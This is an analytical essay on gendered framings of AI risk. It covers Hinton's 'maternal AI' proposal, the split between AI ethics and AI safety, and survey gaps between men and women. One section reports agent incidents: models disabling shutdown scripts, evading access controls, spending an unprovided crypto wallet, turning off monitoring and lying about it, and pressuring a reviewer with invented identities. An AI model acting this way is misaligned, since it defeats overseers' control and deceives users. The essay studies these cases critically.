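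The origin of a belief therefore matters most when the believer's word is the only evidence for it. If a famous scientist says that AI will probably take over and gives no reasons, it is fair to ask whether status, money or favourite films influenced that view. Russell's robot example does not depend on anyone's word, so a woman who had never seen a science fiction film would get the same result from the same numbers.

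The status argument, at least as Koçak and colleagues summarise it, commits the fallacy, because its conclusion is that talk of existential risk reflects male anxiety "rather than objective risk assessment". Pinker, Zador and LeCun mostly avoid it. They argue that the prediction is doubtful because intelligence does not supply goals, and then offer male projection as an explanation of why people believe it anyway. Their argument is incomplete, but it is about machines rather than the people who fear them. Rudra allows that the warnings may be legitimate and mainly criticises the politicians' motives, so most of her article could be true whatever AI turns out to do.

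Diagnoses of this kind are also easy to reverse. A man who is proud of his superior intelligence might just as easily insist that no machine will ever outdo him. A critic could also attribute LeCun's claim that the danger was exaggerated to his employer's heavy investment in AI at the time.

Other explanations of the same fear do not involve men. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), a thinking machine contradicts the common belief that minds are immaterial. People protect that belief by crediting the machine with an immaterial mind, which makes it seem to change from a "faithful servant" into a "rebellious menace". This explanation fits the fear about as well as alpha-male psychology does. To choose between the two, researchers would need evidence such as whether people preoccupied with rank fear a takeover more than equally well-informed people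 who are not. A difference between men's and women's survey answers would be relevant but not decisive, because men and women differ in many other ways.

### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", and LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Both statements are out of date in 2026. Companies now give models long tasks and let them act by themselves, and in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to.

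In *Shutdown resistance*, an experiment by Palisade Research, some models behaved much like the coffee robot. They changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital data, but the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. In another, a model paid for something it needed with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. Both models questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting properly, and then continued. The second decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

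These cases count against Pinker's claim that the ability to interpret people's intentions is part of intelligence and will keep a capable system out of trouble. If their written reasoning is a good guide to what produced their behaviour, the models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway.

Bengio's explanation is that training may have rewarded cheating. When an automated grader doesn't detect cheating, the model still gets points and becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and did not consistently flag what the agent had done. If Bengio is right, careless scoring is enough to teach a system to get past obstacles, even if nobody gives it a lust for power.

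Later in October, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of them turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been instructed not to send messages during a search. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match the version it was copying, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested this behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Neither agent clearly gained anything by escaping the monitor, so these cases fit instrumental convergence less well than the stolen payment does. They may have more to do with misread instructions, although that would not explain why the second agent lied to the user.

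In October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) returned to the test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, to examine why the model had done so. The institute had reviewed 122 test runs across seven models, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). It had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The runs are therefore a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

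They do bear on another of Pinker's reassurances, that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". The agent needed a person to approve its code, and it invented identities to pressure that person into approving it. A more capable system might be better at getting human cooperation by deceit.

### Unwanted means or a drive to dominate

In most of these cases, an agent got past an obstacle to its task in a way nobody had authorised. This is good evidence that AI systems can use harmful means to reach a goal even when nobody designed them to, but much weaker evidence that they desire control. None of these agents is known to have tried to keep power it had gained but no longer needed.

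Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him. In a man, this would look like wounded pride. But the attack was also a way to pressure the maintainer to reverse his decision, and the agent could have learned from human writing that people sometimes respond to rejection this way. The incident alone cannot show which explanation is right.

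The case closest to a drive is one OpenAI disclosed in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an unreleased model left notes during training that told its future self to disregard its normal constraints. In one note, the model wrote that it did not "answer to corporations or governments" and should feel "no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but still worth investigating. The notes contain requests for independence and describe the user as an equal, which falls short of a desire to rule anyone. The model may also have been imitating the messages people write to talk chatbots out of their rules, which the notes resemble. Still, the notes are harder to explain by an obstacle or a task than the payment and hospital records cases are, and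 they leave open the possibility that training can produce something like a standing preference for freedom from control.

The coffee robot example suggests how to tell the difference. If no one could ever switch the robot off, it would gain nothing by disabling its switch, and it would leave the switch alone if disabling it hindered its task even slightly. A robot that disabled the switch anyway would have some other reason. Researchers could likewise offer an agent extra access or authority that does not help with its task, or that makes the task slightly harder, and see whether it accepts. If the agent kept accepting across many unrelated tasks, that would be evidence for a drive. Accidents like the ones OpenAI disclosed seldom provide this test, because the agent usually had a use for whatever it took.

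Whether an AI agent resists being switched off only as a means to finish its task, or from a standing drive, would affect how to make such systems safer. If resistance is only a means, engineers can reduce it by giving agents short tasks, because the reason to resist ends with the task, as LeCun said of a robot fetching coffee. A standing drive would carry over from one task to the next. But some jobs, such as keeping a company profitable, have no end, so an agent doing one would always have a reason to stay switched on.

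## AI as servant and as mother

An agent that is given a short task, finishes it and waits for the next one has the role of a servant. Companies have sold AI in this role for years, often with a woman's name and voice, as with Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Microsoft named its assistant Cortana after a character in the 2001 video game *Halo*, a female AI who helps the player and sometimes appears as a sexualised hologram.

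### The obedient assistant

In *Theorizing Femininity in AI*, the media scholar Daniel Sutko compares these products with two stories about men who fall in love with machines. In the Victorian novel *Tomorrow's Eve*, a scientist builds a female android for an aristocratic friend who wants to replace his shallow wife. In the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely divorced man begins a relationship with his virtual assistant. The novel was written in the era of the gramophone and early photography, and the film was made in the era of the smartphone. Sutko argues that in both periods femininity domesticated a strange new technology by making it look as if it already belonged in the home.

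The servant framing draws partly on the work AI assistants do. Siri keeps the calendar, makes calls and sends reminders, as a secretary would. The ideal woman in stories about AI is also replaceable, since her mind can go into a different body or do without one. Her intelligence has limits too. Alexandrine Royer's summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) quotes Sutko's description of the ideal AI as "helpful but not willful, smart but not overly so".

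Sutko also cites a case from business history, in which telephone companies hired women as operators because people credited women with better manners, hearing and attention to detail. Because employers acted on the stereotype, this case is better evidence than the two stories, which cannot show how buyers respond to a female voice.

The servant picture becomes misleading when the system is more capable than its user. An employer controls a servant by giving orders, judging the work and, if necessary, dismissing the servant. Suppose a factory owner lets an AI system handle purchasing. In the first month she checks every order. Two years later the system places 3,000 orders a week, nobody at the factory knows the suppliers, and she approves whatever it proposes. The system is still polite and she can still dismiss it, but production would stop if she did. Sutko noticed a small version of this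 when he found that using Siri had trained him to enunciate and to ask only certain kinds of questions.

### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton wants to abandon the picture of AI as a servant. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", as *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"* quotes him. He explained, "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully." Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports him saying that the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He admitted he did not know how to build such a system.

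*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), a transcript published that December, is the fullest record of Hinton's reasoning. Hinton said technology bosses picture AI as a brilliant executive assistant, "probably female", who makes everything work while they take the credit. He called the wish to keep AI subservient "a sort of classic male view of the world", close to Pinker's idea that dominance is a male trait. He said a huge amount of evolution went into letting babies control their mothers: a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares. By then he had held this view for only a few months.

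Hinton has repeated the proposal through 2026, with growing doubts. In Toronto that spring he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reported that cognitive scientists disputed the proposal after he spoke in New York in late May. At a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, he asked developers to build in lasting concern for people but questioned whether it would survive in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Ten months earlier he had told Zhao that such a system would not want to change.

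His argument needs four claims to be true:

1. A baby controls its mother, although she is far more intelligent.
2. There is no other example of this, so it is the one to copy.
3. Developers can train the same kind of care into AI, and it will last.
4. People looked after by such an AI would still run their own lives.

Hinton does not state the claim about freedom, but without it the proposal would offer survival under AI's control rather than a good future.

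### Does the baby control the mother?

A baby has a lot of influence over when its mother sleeps and what she does with her day. But it cannot make her turn back if she carries it onto a ferry, however much it cries, and it has no say in where they live, what it eats or whether it is vaccinated.

The example of a mother and baby shows that a helpless being can be safe with a much more capable one, which matters, but it does not show that the helpless one is in charge. In a world of AI mothers, humans would therefore have lost control, although life might be pleasant. Hinton partly accepts this. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, and that the task is to make it not want to.

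His claim that there is no other example is false as he words it. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can spread by making a dog bite. Pets get their owners out of bed. A client can direct a far cleverer lawyer, because the client can hire somebody else and a court can punish the lawyer for cheating.

None of these is a better model for superintelligence. Nobody wants to live as a parasite, and the lawyer example depends on judges as clever as the lawyer. But that example does suggest that outside enforcement can protect a weaker party even without affection. Hinton uses a version of this idea when he says that other AI mothers would have to restrain one that went rogue. A single example also cannot show that parenting is "the only good outcome", as he put it in Las Vegas. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, proposed at the same conference that people and AI form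 collaborative relationships. Yann LeCun replied that developers should hard-wire both "submission to humans" and "empathy", according to illuminem.

### Can developers train care that lasts?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal feeling depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, and a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

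Biology supports the first half. Damage to certain core brain regions makes both rats and sheep lose interest in their young, according to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*. But this also supports Hinton's argument. If care depends on particular circuits rather than on intelligence in general, either can exist without the other, and an engineer might build something from other materials that does what those circuits do. People protected by an AI would need it to act with concern, whether or not it felt anything.

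Thagard's point about incentives is harder to answer because it is about behaviour. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes writers who agree with Thagard but think missing biochemistry is only part of the problem, since simulated emotion is "strategic". A system that learned to sound concerned because sounding concerned scored well would have no reason to continue when something else scored better.

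*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests a solution in a tiny artificial world. A "mother" network raises a "child" network, which can earn rewards from its own task or bring water to people who get thirsty. The water may be poisoned. The mother stops harmful actions and teaches the child to score each action from 0 to 1 by its effect on the other person, including what the action leaves possible afterwards. If any actions score at least 0.5, the child may choose only among those.

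Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned, and two steps remain. Handing it over scores 0. Continuing the child's own task does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action the child may take.

Instead of using a veto, a designer might multiply the reward for each action by its score. If helping scores 1 and is worth 3 points, while ignoring the person to do the child's own task scores 0.2 and is worth 10, helping earns 3 and ignoring the person earns 2, so the child helps. If the task becomes worth 20, ignoring the person earns 4, and the child stops helping, which is the failure Thagard worries about. The veto prevents this however large the reward. In 486 test episodes that combined water and speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm after the mother had gone.

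The experiment is good evidence that care can survive further learning and growing temptation when somebody has defined harm in advance and the learner cannot alter the veto. But Balogh's child distinguishes only 27 kinds of situation, and there is no general result on whether it would choose to keep the mechanism. The experiment therefore leaves open the part of the proposal that Hinton himself now doubts.

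Hinton originally argued that an AI's maternal instincts would be permanent because most mothers would refuse to switch off their own, knowing the baby would suffer. The logic is sound, but it is an instance of instrumental convergence and applies to almost any goal, so it would make mistaken goals permanent too. An AI mistakenly trained to care about people's comfort instead of their welfare would defend that goal just as firmly.

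Hinton's proposal gives companies no reason to start work on maternal AI. Andrew Pery, an AI ethics specialist at the software company ABBYY, thinks the obstacle is financial rather than a lack of imagination, because companies profit from attention and speed. Pery wants the law to impose duties of loyalty and strict liability on them instead. The two ideas are compatible, since a law could also require work on maternal AI.

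### The parent who knows best

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his Las Vegas talk that the mother metaphor was "the wrong way to frame it". Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked or choose to give up their dignity.

A loving parent is a harder case for Hinton than a cruel one. If a six-year-old refuses a vaccination and his mother holds his arm still, most people would say she is right to. Thirty years later, he decides to leave a secure job to open a restaurant, and she is sure it will fail. If she locked him in the house until the lease fell through, she would wrong him, even if she were right about the restaurant.

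If a large enough gap in understanding justifies overruling someone, as it may with a six-year-old who does not grasp what a disease is, then a superintelligence could always be justified in overruling every adult. An adult knows what a restaurant costs, but to a superintelligence his grasp of his situation might look as poor as the child's. If adults instead have a right to make their own mistakes however large the gap, the AI needs to respect that right as well as to care, and maternal instinct towards a baby does not include that respect.

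Real mothers mostly learn this respect as their children grow up, but in Hinton's picture nobody grows up. One of his Toronto slides described AI mothers wanting people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) instead makes people the parents, who gradually loosen their control as an AI matures. That is closer to how families work, but the growing freedom goes to the AI.

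Hinton recognized the problem in September 2026, when he said that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). It would take control only when its mission required it, but it would decide when that was.

Developers could try to train an AI to care in a narrower way, so that it warns the man about the restaurant and then helps him open it. They would still have to decide what it does when people want something irreversible, or when people want to switch it off and it predicts that they will suffer without it. A motherly AI that people could not switch off would reassure only those who were sure they would never need to.

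Li's objection therefore succeeds against the claim about freedom, but it does not supply an alternative. Li described AI as a powerful tool, which implies that its users control it, but Hinton thinks a superintelligence would not stay under human control. If he is right, people who want to preserve human agency still need a way to do it.

### Mothers and the word "mother"

Marie Boran, a technology journalist, calls the proposal sexist in effect, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Some coverage went further than Hinton did. Boran quotes the phrase "traditional femininity", which was a reporter's paraphrase in *tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025).

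Others doubt the maternal instinct itself. Harrison Dupré points out in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women feel no immediate bond with a new baby, and that research keeps finding that mothers often learn attachment over time. Harrison Dupré also quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men spent decades "selling an image of what a mother should be". This is a fair complaint about the word "instinct", but it weakens the proposal less, because attachment learned through experience sounds more like something a developer could train than a reflex that appears at birth does.

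Hinton's defenders can reply that "mother" stands for lasting, selfless concern, whoever shows it. A father raising a baby alone would serve the argument equally well, and replacing "mother" with "devoted parent" would leave all four claims as strong or as weak as before. This reply supports the argument but not the wording, because Hinton chose hormones and crying babies as his evidence and contrasted the mother with a "male view" of control. The assistant and the mother also both do kinds of work that people have long expected of women, though the mother cares for others without having to obey them.

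### Care ethics

Care ethics is an approach to moral philosophy, associated with Nel Noddings among others, that begins with people's dependence on one another rather than with general rules. It differs from maternal AI, although both use the word "care". It does not predict what a superintelligence would do, and someone who accepts it can reject Hinton's plan.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on this tradition and gives a reason to reject it. For Rousse, caring means that people and projects matter to someone. This is not good in itself, since drug cartels care about their business. Ethical care must also respect autonomy, reciprocity and freedom from domination. A good caregiver helps the other person become able to act and care independently.

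That standard is hard for a perfect AI mother to meet. Stuart Russell worries that people who leave everything to machines will forget how to run their own civilisation, becoming "passengers on a cruise ship". Rousse fears that they would also lose the habit of caring, which takes practice in noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to others. An AI system that writes a person's condolence letter to a widow takes away a chance to practise, but it could instead help by asking what the person remembers about her husband.

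A much older version of the fear appears in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", which the writer Brian Christian (2025) retells in an essay on care and AI. People in the story live alone in small apartments, where a Machine provides thorough care, including food and sleep.

Rousse does not measure whether AI is eroding these skills, and AI could instead strengthen them. A nurse who spends two fewer hours on forms could spend that time with patients, unless the hospital responds by employing fewer nurses.

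## Who is heard on AI risk, and how men and women differ

Researchers who study how AI affects nurses, patients and clerks today mostly call their field AI ethics, while those who study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control mostly call theirs AI safety. Some critics describe this as a split between women, who deal with harms already happening, and men, who worry about the end of the world. There is fairly good evidence that the two fields are separate, but only weak evidence that they divide by sex.

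### Two fields with overlapping problems

AI ethics covers bias, privacy, working conditions, environmental impact and the power of the companies that build AI. AI safety ranges from reliability, such as whether a system still works on unfamiliar data, to loss of control and catastrophe. A hospital model that misses liver disease more often in women than in men could interest researchers in both fields. Ethics researchers might ask who chose the training data and how a patient could challenge a wrong diagnosis, while safety researchers might ask why the model fails on some patients and how to catch the failure before doctors rely on the model.

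The two sides clashed in public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harm the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of this dispute to a disagreement about facts. People in AI safety generally think that someone will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The two groups also weigh harms differently. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who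 are already the most burdened.

Bristow and colleagues warn that these are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. They also object to calling bias a "near-term" problem, which suggests that it will soon go away, and to using "safety" only for extinction risk, which suggests that a biased police system does not endanger anyone.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 3,550 AI ethics and safety papers collected up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination. Hardly any of them covered AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and hardly any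 safety papers covered algorithmic management at work or the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision.

The most common category of risk in the safety papers was badly specified systems, which includes poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks, rather than catastrophe. Safety and ethics researchers both worked on faulty benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and the difficulty of understanding how models reach their answers, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers wanted explanations so that somebody could be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Safety papers have grown more similar to ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

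### How rarely the two fields work together

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are further apart than their topics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors, from about 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

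That figure probably describes only the specialists. It is higher than the figures for safety researchers alone (73.5%) and ethics researchers alone (68.2%). For every 100 links between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a field. This calculation works only if it excludes "mixed" authors, whose papers used keywords from both lists and who made up 51% of the network.

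If specialists chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of their links would be on their own side, so 83.1% still indicates strong separation. The 51% also overstates how many people work in both fields, because a safety researcher who used an ethics keyword just once counts as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics author were connected within five steps, where each step is a shared paper. The expected figure with randomly shuffled labels was 21.5%, so the barrier is real but moderate. They also warn that links between the two fields depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But that figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general, with a small number of prolific authors connecting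 everyone else.

### Whether the division is between women and men

According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics complain that AI safety consists mostly of "highly-educated white men" from fairly affluent backgrounds, who may overlook problems they have never had. The two literature studies cannot test this because neither reports the sex of the authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left the sociology of the two communities for others to study.

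Supporting the claim would require comparing the share of men in AI safety with the share in AI ethics, and finding a large difference. The figure for AI safety alone would not be enough, because women make up roughly a quarter of the world's technology workforce, according to figures quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*. If men were 75% of safety researchers, the field would be about as male as the rest of the industry.

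Even if the share of men differs greatly between AI safety and AI ethics, a researcher's sex could be a poor guide to which field they work in. Suppose each field had 1,000 authors, and men were 75% of those in safety and 55%, still a majority, of those in ethics. Of the 1,300 men, 750 (58%) would work in safety, so guessing that a man worked in safety would be wrong 42% of the time.

Authorship data would also not show who gets heard, because women could write half the papers in a field and still receive few of the citations, grants or invitations to testify. A good study would ask authors their gender, since first names are an unreliable guide in several languages, and then compare citations for papers of similar age and topic. It would also have to account for discipline, because if ethics draws more on the social sciences and safety more on computer science, a gender difference between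 the fields could just reflect who studied what at university.

The best-known argument about AI takeover does not divide neatly by sex, since Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun and Pinker on the other are all men.

### What the Bletchley agenda left out

The organisers of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 sorted risks into misuse and loss of control. On the day the summit opened, Swali (2023) pointed out in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, written for the think tank Chatham House, that the published programme referred to "global inequalities" but never mentioned gender.

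Swali listed harms to women that the programme left out. Recruitment software had recommended fewer women for jobs. Models for predicting liver disease were more likely to miss it in women than in men. More capable AI could make it easier to produce deepfakes and to harass women and children online. Swali also argued that "alarmist narratives" about catastrophe distract from these everyday harms. The agenda shows what the organisers left out, but not what would otherwise have received attention.

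People who put catastrophe first reply that extinction would harm everyone. According to Bristow and colleagues, these people present their priorities as impartial and worry that fixing only today's harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. There are about 4 billion women and girls, so a 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 40 million of them, which would be good reason for someone who cared only about women to put it on the agenda. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be four. The reply is therefore as strong as the case that the danger is likely, which the two sides dispute.

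The reply also works only for extinction, since other catastrophes could harm some people much more than others. Swali notes, for example, that biological weapons can damage fertility and reproductive health, which affects women and men differently. The organisers could have discussed this under misuse without giving up their focus on extreme risks. The liver disease models would have fitted too, since a test that fails for half the population is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

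One critic quoted by Bristow and colleagues explains elites' interest in extinction risk by saying that they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". That may be a good explanation of why rich men chose this cause, but it doesn't affect the probability of extinction.

### Half a point on a ten-point scale

In the same month as the summit, Beatrice Magistro and four colleagues surveyed 3,049 adults in the United States and Canada about generative AI. Their paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the technology's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The respondents had volunteered for a YouGov survey panel,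 as Caltech notes, so they may differ from the general population.

The women's average was 11% higher than the men's. Magistro's university reported this in Northeastern Global News as women being "about 11% more likely" than men to think that the risks outweigh the benefits. That is a mistake, because an average rating doesn't show how many people hold a view. If 38% of men had answered 5 and the rest 4, and 87% of women had answered 5 and the rest 4, the averages would be 4.38 and 4.87, yet nobody would have answered above the midpoint of 5.

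The 11% figure also depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had used 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the averages would have been 5.87 and 5.38, and the same gap would have been 9%. The difference is clearer in points. Women rated AI about half a point riskier than men did on the 0-to-10 scale, and both averages were slightly below the midpoint.

Magistro and colleagues also offered respondents a hypothetical choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. More women than men chose the certain money. Men and women who were willing to gamble saw similar risks in AI, and a clear gap appeared only among those who preferred the certain $1,000. This suggests that general attitudes to risk partly explain the gap.

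In an experiment, each respondent read about an employer considering generative AI. The stated chance of a net gain in jobs varied from 100% down to 30%. When a gain was certain, men and women supported the plan about equally. When the chance was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Women's support for government regulation also rose as the outlook for jobs worsened, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

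Magistro concludes that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment shows that job prospects matter more to women's support than to men's, but it does not isolate uncertainty, because lowering the chance of a gain also makes the expected result worse. If an employer will either add ten jobs or cut ten, the expected result is ten more jobs when the chance of a gain is 100%, and four fewer when it is 30%. Even somebody who did not mind uncertainty would support the second plan less. Women may therefore have reacted more strongly to the likely job losses than to the uncertainty. Offering other respondents a certain loss of four jobs would help to separate these explanations.

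### Experts and the race with China

The gap between men and women also exists among people who work on AI. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center (2025), 63% of male AI experts and 36% of female ones expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public. The gap in percentage points is wider among experts, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain it. Expertise was associated with a bigger difference than sex was, and even female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public.

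A headline figure for "experts" can also depend on who they are. Given these numbers, Pew Research Center's overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. If the survey had included equal numbers of men and women, and each group had answered as it did, the total would have been about 50%. eWeek reports that too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to analyse their views separately, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

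Pew asked about AI's overall effect, so a pessimistic answer could reflect worry about bias, unemployment or a machine takeover. The gap therefore does not show that female experts favour the concerns of AI ethics over those of AI safety.

The best available survey on the AI race with China is RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which polled 2,000 Americans. Men rated American dominance in AI as more important than women did, but the published summary doesn't give separate figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. Among all respondents, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10.

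People who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. Familiarity made no difference to how much they worried about China leading. RAND suggests that many Americans want the US to lead more because of the technology's opportunities than because of China.

### What could explain the gaps

Magistro and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from attitudes to risk and partly from women having more to lose. Women hold many of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI could replace and relatively few of the technical jobs it could create. In the survey, women without a university degree held jobs more exposed to AI than those of men without one. But women with degrees also rated AI as riskier than men with degrees did, so a lack of education alone does not explain the gap.

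Employment figures give this explanation mixed support. Pew's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reports that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. But the OECD finds that women and men face about the same exposure overall, and that women's employment grew faster than men's in highly exposed occupations between 2012 and 2022, the decade just before Magistro's survey. Women who felt threatened in 2023 may have been right about what was coming, but they weren't reacting to a general loss of these jobs to men.

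Women may also have had less contact with the technology. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that women reported using AI less, knowing less about it and feeling more anxious about it than men did. It attributes this partly to stereotypes that steer women away from technical subjects. If lack of contact were the main cause of the gap in attitudes, the gap should shrink as women start using AI. American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, yet women remain more sceptical of AI's effect on their lives (Park, *The Gender Gap in AI*, 2026). These figures come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February (*Pew finds women more skeptical of AI despite similar chatbot use*, 2026). Men do use chatbots more often, so their experience with AI still differs from women's.

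Finally, women may be basing their views on worse experiences with AI. A woman who has seen a classmate's face in a pornographic deepfake has learned something about AI that a question about lotteries, which measures general attitudes to risk, would miss. None of the surveys separates the effect of such experiences from that of a general dislike of risk, and both could easily contribute.

### Why a gap in opinion does not make a frame masculine

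RAND's survey does not by itself show that the race is a masculine frame, because ratings of American dominance also varied by age and education. Older people rated it as more important than younger people did, and people with no more than a high school diploma rated it as less important than others did.

If a gap in opinion between men and women decided whether a fear is masculine or feminine, fear of an AI takeover would be feminine, contrary to the claim that it is a male projection. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared men's and women's scores on nine kinds of worry about AI in a sample of 1,151 people. Women scored slightly higher on fear of a machine revolt, averaging 3.10 against 2.95 for men. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing their jobs to machines, the opposite of what we would expect from the exposure explanation.

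This result also deserves little weight. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more afraid of a machine revolt than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With nine comparisons, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that men and women fear a takeover about equally than that women fear it more.

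In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a much larger share of American respondents, 73%, were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If half the respondents were women, at least 46% of the women must have been concerned, even if every man was. The worry is therefore not confined to men now.

Whether a frame is masculine depends on what people associate with its words and how they treat speakers who use them, as with the vocabulary of nuclear strategists. A frame can be masculine even when men and women hold the same opinions. They could agree about China, for example, and both still hear "winning" as manly and "caution" as timid. But women might rate American dominance lower only because they expect to get fewer of the jobs it would bring. In that case, gender would affect their interests but not what the words mean.

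Researchers could test the effect of gendered language directly by describing the same plan for safety tests as "holding our nerve" to some people and as "taking care" to others. They would ask how masculine the speaker sounded, then measure support for the plan. If the wording changed both the impression of masculinity and the support, and support changed most among people whose impression had changed most, that would be good evidence that gendered language accounted for some of the change in support. Surveys that only compare men's and women's opinions cannot provide this evidence.

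## What experiments and polls show about race and extinction messages

Researchers have tested several messages about AI, including warnings of an arms race and of extinction, by showing them to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who had not seen them. The effects on opinion were mostly small. A poll without random assignment cannot measure a message's effect, but comparing polls shows how much people's answers depend on what they have to weigh.

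### An early test of arms race messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment on 2,000 American adults, whom the polling firm YouGov surveyed in June 2018. A control group read no message, and three other groups each read one:

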